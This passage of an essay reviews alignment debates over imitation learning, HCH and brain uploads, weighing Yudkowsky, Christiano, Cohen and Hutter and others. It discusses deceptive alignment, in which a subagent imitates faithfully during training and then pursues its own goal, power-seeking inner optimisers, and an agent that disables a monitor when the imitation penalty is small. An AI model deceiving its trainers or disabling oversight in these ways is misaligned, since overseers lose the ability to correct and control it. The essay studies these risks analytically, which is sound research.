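
0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0060 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.6%.

Over ten cases, the rulings switch principle more than four times on average. A real person would have made each ruling, but almost no series of ten is what any one person in the pool would have produced, so patients could fairly complain that the hospital has no policy.

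Fresh draws also help anyone looking for a particular answer. Suppose one person in twenty would agree to switch off a safety check. If a user asks one randomly chosen person ten times, and that person answers consistently, the chance of getting a yes is 5%. If each of the ten requests goes to a new randomly chosen person, the chance of getting at least one yes is about 40%.

A good predictor avoids the problem if its input includes its earlier answers. If it first rules for the patient with the most to gain, an answer only the 60% group could have given, it predicts that group's answer in the next case too. In each run, it therefore applies one principle to all ten cases, the majority's in 60% of runs and the minority's in 40%.

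The plain HCH tree has no such shared history. If the person at the top sends the ten cases to ten copies, each answer is sampled independently, and no copy knows what the others decided. Distillation doesn't fix any inconsistencies, because the next model learns to reproduce the tree's answers. The person at the top may notice a conflict and send the cases back, but only if the replies are detailed enough to reveal it.

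Giving a model its own earlier answers can also mislead it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked, even though the true chance is still one half. Similarly, a model that imitates a doctor and guesses at a diagnosis may then treat the guess as something the doctor knew.

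So a model's earlier answers are good evidence of whom it is imitating, but not of facts that this person would have known. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its own actions as interventions. It learns from what happens after an action, but draws no conclusion about hidden facts from having chosen it. In the box example, its estimate for each box stays at one half until it looks inside. But if developers applied the same rule to the demonstrator's principles, the blend would return, because the first kidney ruling would no longer affect the second. The model needs to settle on one person and keep imitating them, without treating its own guesses as that person's knowledge.

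Dai had raised a similar issue about Cohen's households, asking whether an imitation of a group would give a different name each time someone asked. Cohen offered the household numbers as the solution. Dai also noted that if the system used a different hypothesis at each step, it might give two different answers to the same question about the weather. Cohen suggested sampling a whole sequence of actions together, but conceded that actions before and after a real human's turn could still contradict each other.

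Labels would work in a tree too. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) describes training in which the model learns which teacher recommended each action, and so learns a separate policy for each. If every sub-question carried the same person's label, copies of that person would answer all ten kidney cases. The person at the top could also write the principle into each question, but that would work only for principles people can put into words.

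Lowering the temperature is a cruder fix. At a temperature of 0.1, the model would give the majority's answer in about 98% of cases, and all ten rulings would agree about 84% of the time. The views of the other 40% would have almost no effect. That is fine if the minority is making mistakes at chess, but much harder to defend if it holds a reasonable view about kidneys.

Real people aren't as consistent as the people in this example. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) analyses demonstrations by people asked to teach a task. Only 70.0% of them fitted a model of a teacher better than a model of someone just doing the task. A model in which each person mixes the two strategies, even in a ratio of 99 to 1, fitted the demonstrations far better than either pure strategy. Copying one person therefore reduces inconsistency without removing it. Still, blending is mainly a design fault, and developers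 who keep track of identities can avoid most of it. Dai's objection is harder to answer, because it applies equally to a perfectly consistent copy of one person.

### Selecting the people

The obvious reply is to copy only wise and careful people, which surely helps. Standard imitation methods treat all demonstrations as equally good, and *VILD* (2019) points out that the resulting model averages the decisions of amateurs and experts. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) deals with this by giving each demonstrator a score, α, the probability that any given action of theirs came from the best possible policy. This presupposes that a best policy exists. Driving has something close to one, but there is no agreed best policy for allocating kidneys or deciding what to do about sentient creatures in a game.

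Screening also has to be extremely good if the pool is large. The ten-level tree described earlier makes about 1.1 billion calls. If one demonstrator in a thousand is dangerous and the model picks a demonstrator at random for each call, about 1.1 million calls get a dangerous person's answers. Copying a single person avoids this, but choosing the wrong person affects every call. Excluding people with obvious disorders isn't enough either. One commenter on a related post argued that slavery and genocide never depended on psychopaths alone, and that ordinary people took part through self-interest, convenient false beliefs and fear of their peers.

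The hardest thing to test is how a candidate for copying would behave with enormous power, and no interview can show this for power that nobody has ever held. Most people deal mainly with others of roughly equal strength, which may account for much of their good behaviour. People treat animals, which can't retaliate, far worse than they treat each other. Power doesn't corrupt everyone in the same way, though, since some people become vegans.

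Shah hoped that training could remove the supervisors' worst failings. Dai asked how anyone would train a person to withstand deliberate manipulation. Christiano answered by distinguishing the people who help train a corrigible system, meaning roughly one that is helpful and keeps its user in control, from the people who then use it. Developers can select and train the first group, but Christiano thinks most of the group's faults can't be removed, so developers should also design the process to tolerate those that remain. The users are the public, and selecting better supervisors won't make them wiser. For them, Christiano suggests research into how people deliberate well, AI that is better at helping people work out what they want, and rules that protect them from manipulative products.

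By default, the laboratory would choose the people to copy. Christiano usually pictures the overseer as something like a Google engineer, and the user as an ordinary visitor to the company's website. He expects the system to be imperfectly corrigible because the engineers' motives are imperfect, as is true of other technologies. Kosoy argues that a scheme that uses imitations to protect the world from dangerous AI works by giving a small group power over everyone else, which makes democratic control hard to add. Kosoy also thinks making the process transparent could undermine its safety.

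One alternative is to represent many outlooks without blending them. Dale and Saad argue for a parliamentary approach to alignment in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. In a moral parliament, delegates for different moral views bargain and vote. Each delegate could be a consistent copy of one person, so disagreements would be visible instead of showing up as random changes of policy, but someone would still have to decide how many seats each view gets.

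### Short, dull tasks and many checkers

Another reply is that nobody in HCH would feel powerful, because each copy answers only one modest question. A person who spends ten minutes checking whether a paragraph matches its source has little opportunity for ambition, and a short message leaves less room for manipulation than months of conversation. This is a good answer to the fear that power will corrupt the copies.

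Splitting work into smaller tasks exposes each copy to less that could corrupt it, but can also keep the person's good judgement from reaching the final answer. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai compares being helpful to translating. A translator relies on knowledge that they can't write down and can use only when they see a whole sentence. A person's sense of what it means to help someone, and to leave them in control, may work the same way. If so, a copy who receives a tiny fragment of a request won't have enough context to use it. Some questions also can't be made dull, because at some point a copy has to decide something like whether the creatures in the game matter.

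Copies could also check each other's work. Suppose each checker misses a bad argument one time in ten. If their lapses are independent, three checkers will all miss it only one time in a thousand. But if the argument exploits a weakness they share, they will all miss it one time in ten, and copies of the same person share all their weaknesses. Similarly, Shah observed that pictures designed to fool one image classifier often fool others with a different structure, so combining several gives little protection. Copies can therefore catch slips of attention, but they are poor at catching errors that come from the person's character or beliefs. A mixed pool of people does better at this, provided that each checker remains a distinct person. Even good checkers can still fail as a group if they are badly organised.

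### Compared with what?

Dai's examples show that people fall short of an ideal, but developers have to choose among systems they could build. The LessWrong reader who called humans unaligned said in the same comment that humans working for ten minutes might still be the least bad option. Dai wants designers to stop assuming that people are safe and to ask whether each design makes human failings better or worse, but doesn't argue that AI should avoid learning from people. AI could also help people reflect, or take over some decisions they handle badly.

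In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue against the claim that imitation would cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept extinction. A system that seized control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. This is the strongest reply to the claim that humans are unfriendly by default, because the typical person, however foolish, doesn't want everyone dead.

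It doesn't address Habryka's accident, though, since someone can destroy a great deal without wanting to. It also has little bearing on disasters short of extinction, such as a permanent tyranny or a world permanently settled on a mistaken morality. And nobody has ever had total control, so there is no record of how a person uses it. Cohen has said elsewhere that he considers such worries fairly minor compared with the standard risk from AI, as long as the system learns from well-adjusted people.

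Habryka sounds more hopeful in a later discussion. He would expect a great future from an upload of himself that became more intelligent slowly and had time to reflect, and a pretty good one from a random person's upload if someone chose a sensible path for it. He argues that people have instincts for fairness and that much of the cruelty in history came from scarcity. He expects far worse from Anthropic's model Claude under the same treatment, because he thinks its preferences are alien. Another participant ranked who should undergo such an increase in intelligence. A very careful humanity came first, followed by the best individual human, a random philosophy professor and a random human, with Claude below an octopus. These are intuitions, but they come from people who take human failings seriously and still prefer a human starting point.

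Selecting people carefully, keeping tasks short and using independent checkers each reduce the danger, but none of them makes a person safe to scale up without limit. These safeguards are most convincing for work close to what people already do, such as reviewing code, and least convincing if HCH is meant to decide what humanity should value. Copying humans looks safer than building other kinds of AI, but only if training produces a copy of the human and nothing else.

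## The case that the imitating machine is itself the danger

Yudkowsky argues that the dangerous part of the scheme would be the learning system a laboratory first needs to produce a faithful copy of a person. This system would have to be far more capable than the person it imitates, and nothing would guarantee that it shared that person's good intentions, so choosing wiser people to imitate would not help.

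### Copying a champion is harder than beating one

An imitator needs the abilities of whatever it imitates in addition to its own. Yudkowsky's example in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* is Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Japanese Go player. A program can beat Shusaku with any winning moves, but to fool a scholar of his games it must play the moves he would have played, so it needs to understand his style as well as the game. Similarly, a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

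Yudkowsky concludes that a machine able to pass a strict Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person, would probably have to be smarter than anyone alive. Exact imitation would be even harder, because the machine would have to be able to learn the equivalent of an entire human brain. He sees no way such a machine could not be superintelligent.

If he is right, the scheme has two problems. Other developers could build a dangerous AI long before anyone could build an exact imitator. The scheme also can't produce the imitator, because it needs the imitator to start. The laboratory would have an untrusted superintelligence and no aligned system to supervise it. Yudkowsky asks why a laboratory that already knew how to make such a powerful machine perform one task faithfully wouldn't use that method to align a powerful AI directly.

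A laboratory could settle for less accurate imitations of people, but Yudkowsky doubts that this would make the learner safe. He thinks a learner would have to be a very powerful AI even to imitate people with an IQ of 90 for a day, well enough that the imitations stayed sensible inside a strange bureaucracy.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, extended the argument to language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. Some text is much harder to predict than to write. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, a model has to predict experimental results that the scientist had already seen before writing them down. Getting better at predicting human text can therefore require abilities beyond those of the people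 who wrote it.

Christiano agreed that a model that kept improving at prediction would eventually become much smarter than a human and think in very unhuman ways. But he replied that we can infer little about a model that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is extraordinarily hard, but a program doesn't have to do anything impressive to win a third of its games.

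Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, added that any real predictor has limited resources and will tend to use them where they help most. The most efficient way to predict someone's systematic mistakes is often to reproduce the reasoning that causes them. A predictor that uses its resources well wouldn't spend them on the person's random slips, which are as unpredictable as lottery numbers.

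Yudkowsky's argument is sound for exact imitation, but it is much weaker for the copies a laboratory would use, since a copy of a programmer doesn't need to make the same typing errors as the original. Christiano doesn't rely on perfect imitation, and hoped that his copies could "mess up all over the place" without becoming unsafe.

### Seven million days of human thought

A laboratory that doesn't trust a powerful predictor could compare its predictions with what real people say. Yudkowsky recalled Christiano describing a version of this idea that used a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one would be faithful. The laboratory would look for cases where the predictors disagreed, ask a real person, and drop the predictors that had done badly. Yudkowsky then estimated how many human answers this would take.

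He imagined a tree of copies that sends a quadrillion messages (10¹⁵), in which a billion bad messages (10⁹) would be enough to corrupt the outcome. A dishonest predictor would then need to produce a bad message only one time in a million. To do this, it takes one millionth of its probability away from the things a human might say and gives it to messages of its own choosing. Each real human answer therefore gets slightly less probability from the dishonest predictor than from an honest one. After n human answers, the odds on the dishonest predictor, relative to the honest one, have fallen by a factor of

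(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

A million answers change the odds against the dishonest predictor by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Seven million change them by e⁷, or about 1,100, which is enough for 1,000-to-1 evidence. Each answer takes a person a day, so seven million answers would take about 19,000 years of human work.

Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million answers because some of the million predictors could gamble by skewing their probabilities in different directions. About a thousand of them could get lucky and build up a 1,000-to-1 lead, which further answers would then have to cancel. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that the laboratory would need 14 million answers for each bad predictor it wanted to remove.

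Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of human answers per bad predictor would be enough. He called this a tricky mathematical problem but not a frightening one, and he didn't describe a solution. Choosing the questions well can reduce the number of answers needed. If a predictor is dishonest on only one question in a million, its disagreement with the others will show which question to ask. But this doesn't help if the predictor has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each question badly. In that case, which is the one Yudkowsky calculated, no single human answer provides much evidence. Christiano's guess therefore depends on some further technique, such as refusing to act when credible predictors disagree.

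Running a million predictors would also take a million times as much computation. Christiano accepted that this would make the approach unworkable, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly do so. He had hoped to represent the whole collection inside one model, but by 2018 he was pessimistic about that too. The arithmetic is therefore mostly an argument against a method he had largely abandoned. It is still a good reason not to rely on sampling a model's ordinary behaviour, because a model can give bad answers so rarely that samples will almost never include one.

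### Which machine comes first

Even if safe imitation is possible, it may arrive too late. Wei Dai raised this concern in the discussion of Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), the post that proposed imitating households. Programs that imitate people accurately enough to be safe are much rarer than generally capable ones, so Dai expected them to take more computing power to find. Imitation would also need recordings of particular people, which cost more than general data about the world. A reckless team could then build a dangerous agent while a careful team was still working on its imitations.

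Cohen answered that building an imitator of people and building an agent that acts in the world are about equally hard, because the agent has to model the people in the world and the imitator has to model what people know about it. Cohen added that the agent also has to plan, which takes more computation. Dai replied that an agent can choose how much detail it needs. It can ignore someone's childhood memories and habitual slips if they don't affect its task, whereas an imitator has no obvious way to tell which details matter.

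Cohen accepted this for tasks such as chess, where modelling people is unnecessary, and partly for driving, but argued that an agent trying to take over the world would have to predict how people would respond to its plans and what would make them suspicious. Dai granted the point for the sake of argument, but still thought a safe imitator would need a more accurate understanding of human values than a dangerous agent, because it has to reproduce what people care about, while the agent needs to know only that people will oppose it.

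Cohen thought a moderately inaccurate copy would still be safe. Training should remove an error as large as representing people as indifferent to human life. A copy with smaller errors would still pursue its goals lazily and with common sense, as people do, and its operators could control it with ordinary rewards and punishments. This is plausible for a copy doing familiar work under supervision, but less plausible for billions of copies working at high speed.

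The history of language models since then partly supports Cohen. Developers first train a model to predict mostly human-written text, then build more capable agents from it, so rough imitation of people was possible before general competence. But Dai was talking about imitation accurate enough to be safe, and nobody knows whether rough imitation is accurate enough.

### A takeover would be a poor imitation

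Cohen and Hutter published the fullest defence of imitation learning in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Their basic argument, which is about what training aims for, is that a system that seized control of humanity and let it die out would be a terrible imitation of anyone. A developer who trains a system for reward is searching for whatever earns the most reward, which might be a takeover, while one who trains an imitator is searching for something indistinguishable from a human. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from imitation learning should have to justify every step in how it would happen.

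Matthew Barnett, commenting on the 2024 preprint by Cohen and Hutter, agreed with their conclusion but not with this argument. Barnett argued that no human has taken total control of humanity because no human has been able to. We therefore have "zero data" on what people would do with such power, and Barnett thought some would certainly use it to subjugate everyone else. In Barnett's view, imitators are probably safe because they won't become powerful enough to take over, and this safety may not last.

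Vasco Grilo, who had posted the preprint for discussion, replied that most people wouldn't seek that much power, because someone who receives $10 million has little reason to take great risks for $10 trillion. Barnett accepted that people value extra money less as they get richer, but still expected more than one person in ten to take the $10 trillion without others' consent if they could.

Barnett is right that the absence of past takeovers is better evidence of people's abilities than of their wishes. This weakens half of the argument. The other half, that very few people would accept human extinction even if they had total control, doesn't depend on whether anyone has had the chance to take over. Barnett was also fairly confident that very few people would accept extinction, though only by extrapolation.

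Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that some people do want extinction or mass death, including some religious extremists and radical environmentalists. Grilo answered that such people are unlikely to control the most powerful models, and that few people who call for a smaller population would be willing to kill anyone. His answer is a reason to expect most imitators to be safe, but it also means an imitator's safety depends on whom its developers choose to imitate.

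The danger from an imitator of ordinary people must therefore come from something training adds. Cohen and Hutter respond to six accounts of how this could happen. In three of them, the imitator ends up planning in a way no human does.

### Planning that no human does

In 2019 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, published *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People make many of their decisions by planning, so a model that imitates those decisions well will probably learn to plan. But it may learn a slightly wrong version of human planning. For example, a person scheduling deliveries might look only three weeks ahead and stop once the schedule is good enough. A model could learn to plan without the three-week limit. Krueger worried that such a model would pursue its goal without limit and seek resources and power to achieve it.

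The tendency of learning methods to favour simple explanations makes this worse, because "achieves the goal as well as possible" is often simpler than "achieves the goal as a human would". If the best way to guarantee the goal is to take control of humanity, a machine that learns the simpler explanation is dangerous.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data rule out the unlimited planner. Such a planner would take over the world to guarantee its deliveries, and no human in the data has done anything like that. Even people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper fall far short of it. Evidence can quickly overcome a preference for simplicity. Suppose that describing the human limits takes 20 extra bits, so the unlimited planner starts out about a million times (2²⁰) more probable than the human-like explanation. If it gives each observed human choice half the probability that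 the human-like explanation gives, 20 choices cancel its advantage. After 100 choices, it is less probable by a factor of 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

A model could also plan like a human in most situations but plan without limit in a few where the human data happen to look optimal. Cohen and Hutter consider this an oddly complicated explanation of all the data. Developers also couldn't exclude the evidence of human planning by collecting only optimal choices, since people generally can't tell which choices are optimal.

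When Cohen first made this argument in 2019, Krueger called it very good but wasn't sure it was decisive. Krueger pictured a neural network learning through a series of "aha" moments. It might discover planning in general first and learn later that people plan within limits, which would leave a dangerous period. This picture of training is reasonable, but the danger depends on what the half-trained model can do. If it can only output predictions for scoring, further training will correct it. The period matters much more if developers let early versions act in the world, or if the model can resist correction.

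Krueger's worry also remains for situations unlike any in the data. If the two explanations agree about everything people have done so far, the data can't distinguish them, and in a new situation the model may follow whichever is simpler. Krueger listed possible remedies and reasons for doubt. For example, developers could choose a kind of model that can't easily represent planning, or the errors might turn out to be harmless. Cohen and Hutter have the stronger argument for familiar work, but not for copies that face new kinds of decisions in a giant tree.

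Yudkowsky similarly argued in a 2023 tweet that a machine that can simulate a person choosing means to an end must contain the ability to choose means to an end. The worry is that this part of the machine will discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and try to control them.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs someone to give it a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose the imitator is predicting a person who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and use a bank account. The routine might work out which emails to send, but it outputs only values in the computer's memory, and no email goes out unless something else sends it. The plan would be dangerous by itself only if the available actions consisted of writing values into that same memory, and imitating a person doesn't require planning over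 such actions.

This is a good answer to the claim that the ability to plan leads by itself to a takeover. It is less reassuring once developers connect the model to email and a bank account, as they do with AI agents. The plans then take effect, but they are the imitated person's plans, so the question is again whether that person is safe to copy.

The third account comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI. A model trained on human text starts to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues the story the way such stories usually go, with the AI taking over. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, though not likely.

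Cohen and Hutter doubt that a model would default to this explanation, because people did in fact write its training data. Someone could deliberately prompt a model to adopt it, as the makers of ChaosGPT did in 2023 when they gave a language model the role of a destructive AI. But the model would then be predicting what a human author would write, and no human author knows how to take over the world. The author might write that the AI "seized the power grid" without giving instructions that would work.

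The reply is convincing about a successful takeover, since the story can't contain knowledge its author lacks. But a villain doesn't need a superhuman plan to blackmail someone or delete a company's files, and plenty of authors could describe how to do either. A model with access to real tools could do such damage while faithfully imitating someone writing fiction. Developers of HCH would therefore have to make sure the model was always imitating a person answering a question, not one inventing a character.

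### A part of the model with its own goal

An inner optimiser is a part of a trained model that pursues a goal of its own. Yudkowsky's general reason for expecting them is an analogy with evolution, discussed in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. Natural selection favoured creatures that left many descendants, but the people it produced have hundreds of other goals and don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Training a model to predict people could likewise produce something that predicts them well but pursues a different goal.

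Christiano replied that evolution made no attempt to prevent unintended goals. Developers can test a model in situations where the goal they want and the likely alternatives lead to different behaviour, and can use a system that is nearly as capable to supervise the training. He compared the task to breeding animals for docility, which is much easier than breeding them to care about one precise thing. The evolution analogy shows that training can produce unintended goals, but it provides little evidence about how often this will happen when developers actively try to prevent it.

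Yudkowsky had described a more specific way this could happen in 2008. To predict accurately, a model sometimes has to decide what to think about. A model predicting a lawyer's next sentence might have to choose between recalling similar contracts and working out what the client wants. Whatever part of the model makes these decisions must aim for accurate predictions. Most goals are easier to achieve with more power, so this part would try to take control of humanity and use the world's resources to improve its predictions.

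Cohen and Hutter answer that this part, which they call a subagent, could hold either of two models of what its choices do. In the simple model, its choices affect only the current computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In the more complicated one, they also change the physical state of a computer on Earth, and through it might affect the outside world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation doesn't affect its surroundings. The subagent should therefore prefer the simple model, and will then never look for a way to influence the world.

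One objection is that predicting people well requires a detailed understanding of the Earth, which includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent has to compare choices, including ones it won't make, but a description of the Earth covers only the choice it does make. To evaluate the others, the subagent would need extra rules for changing that computer's state in its picture of the Earth, which makes the second model more complicated. They add that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, while the usual argument for seeking power applies best to long-term goals.

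Their answer is persuasive for a model that learns from a fixed set of recordings. In the HCH training loop, the model's outputs affect the humans it later has to predict, so their answer holds only if the model is myopic. Scoring each prediction separately encourages myopia, but if training rewarded long-run accuracy, their answer would no longer hold.

Deceptive alignment is the most widely discussed of the six accounts. Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019, mainly for systems that learn by reward. In the imitation version, a subagent has a goal of its own and understands that it is in training. It knows that a bad prediction would lead the training process to change its parameters (the numbers that determine how the network behaves) and perhaps its goal as well. So it imitates people perfectly during training, scoring as well as an honest imitator would, and acts on its own goal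 once training ends.

Cohen and Hutter first question how the subagent would come to believe all this. It exists only because it improved some predictions, and it could do that without believing that the world continues after the network's next update or identifying itself with a particular program on a particular machine. An agent needs to know what its actions do, but it can choose well without a theory of what it is.

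Their second objection is that training would gradually remove the subagent. Some part of the network must work out what the human would do. During training, the subagent only approves that answer, and as they put it, "a rock could do that." The network would predict better if it used the same parameters for something useful, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent can't prevent this, because it must approve the human-like answer to keep its score high, and training still adjusts its parameters when it does.

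The subagent might share its parameters with the part that imitates people. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify people in pictures and musicians in recordings. If developers then train it only on pictures, it will gradually lose its ability to recognise musicians. In the same way, training that uses only the imitation would erode the ability to decide whether to imitate.

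They say this is "not a knockdown argument" and depends on how the network works. One gap is that training pushes only weakly on parameters that barely affect the score, and another is that developers may stop training before the erosion is complete. The objection about beliefs is also less convincing for a language model that has read a great deal about computers and AI training. It may still lack a working picture of its own effects, but it has most of the information needed to form one.

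The case for deceptive alignment in a pure imitator is weak. Deceptive alignment requires a subagent with a lasting goal, and training a model to predict text does little to favor one. This fits with Hubinger later lowering his estimate of the risk from purely predictive models.

### Simulated beings who plant errors

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. The predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes might contain intelligent beings. The beings could guess that somebody elsewhere is using this kind of predictor, and make their universe output the data the predictor has seen. Once the predictor gave their program enough weight, they could insert an error at a moment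 when it would cause people to build an AI that serves the beings' interests. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, explains the idea plainly.

In the discussion of Cohen's *Response to “What does the universal prior actually look like?”* (2021), Christiano retold the story from the beings' point of view. They have spread across their universe and can devote billions of years to studying how such predictors work. The attempt takes few of their resources. Even if there is only a 1% chance that they try, the explanation that involves them loses just 7 bits of weight. They can't know which part of their universe a program would read as its output, but they can write their message in many places at once, such as unusually energetic particle collisions.

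Cohen objected that if the beings have only a probability distribution over the possible output rules, intelligence can't make their guesses any better than that distribution allows. Christiano answered that most output rules are beyond anyone's control and can be ignored, and that the beings could influence many of the others at the same time. Someone who builds an enormous signal is more likely to reach the output than a random camera on Earth.

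Cohen and Hutter make a simpler objection in the published paper. The beings have to choose which data to imitate, so they must draw from some range of important worlds that they could exploit. A program could draw from the same range directly, without simulating any beings. Cohen and Hutter think this direct program is simpler, so the predictor should give it more weight. Specifying where on Earth the data come from is difficult, but the beings have to do it too, so the difficulty gives them no advantage.

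Cohen and Christiano also tried to put numbers on the comparison. Cohen first guessed 96 bits for the route through the beings and 30 bits for the direct program, which would give the direct program 2⁶⁶ (about 7 × 10¹⁹) times as much weight. Christiano suggested a different route, in which a program scans many universes for deliberate signals, and Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. The totals were rough, and the 30 alone could have been anything from 18 to 100.

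Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the better explanation, we should believe that something like them is producing our own experiences. Cole Wyeth, who studies idealised predictors, once had a similar intuition but gives a reason against it in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. We know that any real predictor is part of its world, so Solomonoff induction could favour an explanation that we have good reason to reject.

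Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants would need vast computing power and a strong wish to influence worlds they will never see. Another post, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, objects that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so beings inside a program couldn't simulate anyone who was strictly using it. Wyeth guesses that the predictor probably isn't dangerous in practice.

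Of the six accounts, this one is the least relevant to any imitator a laboratory could build. A neural network doesn't search through every possible program, and it has nowhere near enough computing power to simulate a civilisation. Cohen and Hutter may not have refuted the argument for the idealised predictor, but Christiano himself thinks only that it might be correct for the AI systems people will build.

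### Tyranny, and training by reward

Cohen and Hutter's basic argument covers only extinction. It does not rule out tyranny or serious accidents, because people have caused both many times. But the arguments against inner optimisers still apply to these cases.

The paper also covers only systems trained purely to imitate. It recommends that regulators restrict agents that plan over the long term and treat imitation learners more lightly. However, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2025) notes that all the leading language models are trained by reward after learning to predict. Few of the most capable systems would therefore qualify for the lighter treatment. Christiano's version of iterated amplification probably wouldn't qualify, because it too involves training by reward.

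Developers commonly penalise such a model for moving away from the purely predictive model it started as. If that predictor imitates a trustworthy person, the penalty should discourage anything the person wouldn't do. Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the predictor is Bayesian, meaning it weighs many possible explanations of the person's behaviour. If the predictor is uncertain what the person would do, it has to assign some probability to things the person would never do.

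The standard penalty for always taking an action to which the imitator gives probability p is ln(1/p). If the trusted person would never disable a monitor, the penalty for disabling it should be infinite. But if the imitator gives that action a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is only about 6.9. An agent that expects a reward of 100 for disabling the monitor will still do it, if reward and penalty count equally in its score. An imitator that is safe to run by itself can therefore fail to restrain a more capable agent built from it.

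As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks the person for help when it is uncertain, much like the rule Cohen suggested for the households. This version has a formal guarantee against actions the trusted person would not take, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet compute the imitator without approximations.

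## The case for uploads instead of trained copies

A model trained to predict what a person says may not arrive at those words the way the person does. Supporters of uploads think this makes trained copies unreliable. An upload would reproduce the brain processes behind the words, so it should keep behaving like the person in situations that nobody recorded.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches the original's outputs, and an emulation if it does so by implementing the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far less information than a brain, so many different minds could have written the same one. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't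 in the diary, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

An experiment with simulated animals shows that matching behaviour can reveal little about the process behind it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body. They linked 148 sensors on the body at random to the worm's sensory neurons. They then trained a separate network, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's neurons.

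Different processes can fit the same recordings. This matters little if a copy does only familiar work, but in a new situation those processes can give different answers.

### Wyeth's existence proof

In 2025 Cole Wyeth argued that uploads are the only convincing example of a more intelligent agent aligned with a less intelligent one. Someone could scan a person's brain and run the copy faster than the original. The copy would be more capable but would want nearly the same things. Wyeth expects that an upload of himself would still want to protect his family and prevent human extinction, and would care about him. He accepts that an upload might turn against an original who forced it to work constantly without reward.

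He breaks this view into four claims:

- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical upload cares at least a little about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: an upload can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and can even act purely on what the original wanted before the upload.
- Weak upload necessity: in practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless an upload of that person is at its core, whether or not the designers intended one.
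- Strong upload necessity: it is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that isn't an upload.

Wyeth is confident that weak sufficiency holds and thinks strong sufficiency is roughly true of some people but not others. He also sees a decent chance that strong necessity holds for nearly everyone, because a person's values refer to that person. For example, he wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems himself, which is different from wanting someone to solve them. He also thinks a person's values may be about as complex as their mind, in which case nobody could work out exactly what the person wants without running the mind. An AI that kept improving its model of its user would then end up containing something close to an upload, so alignment would amount to mind uploading with extra steps.

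Wei Dai questioned the necessity claims, arguing that there may be facts about the right way to turn vague and conflicting feelings into definite preferences. If so, an AI could apply them to a person without running a copy of that person. An upload might do worse, because the person may lack the ability or inclination to work out those facts. Wyeth doubts that such facts exist, but replied that his plan doesn't depend on the answer, because the uploads could work on the problem once the immediate danger from AI had passed.

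The case for building uploads requires only that an upload stay close enough to its original to be trusted with power. It doesn't depend on the necessity claims, which are much more speculative than the sufficiency claims.

### Training on old brain recordings

Wyeth's plan is to train an imitator on a person's actions and brain recordings, without waiting for a brain scanner, in the hope that the imitator will gradually become an upload.

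The plan responds to Yudkowsky's claim that a predictor must be smarter than the person it predicts. Suppose a person would give a particular answer one time in a million. A program that behaves like the person needs to run only once to produce an answer, but it might need to run millions of times to estimate how likely that answer is. Prediction is therefore harder than simulation, and training for it might produce something cleverer than the person. But if the model's input fully determined the person's next action, a single accurate simulation would also give a perfect prediction. Adding brain recordings to the input brings the task closer to that case.

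Fresh recordings would make the task too easy, because the model could read off a decision the person had already made. Wyeth therefore wants to use increasingly outdated recordings as training goes on. At first, the recording might stop half a second before the person types a word, then ten seconds before, and later an hour before. As the gap grows, the model has to work out more of the person's thinking itself. Wyeth hopes it will learn to do this the way the person's brain does.

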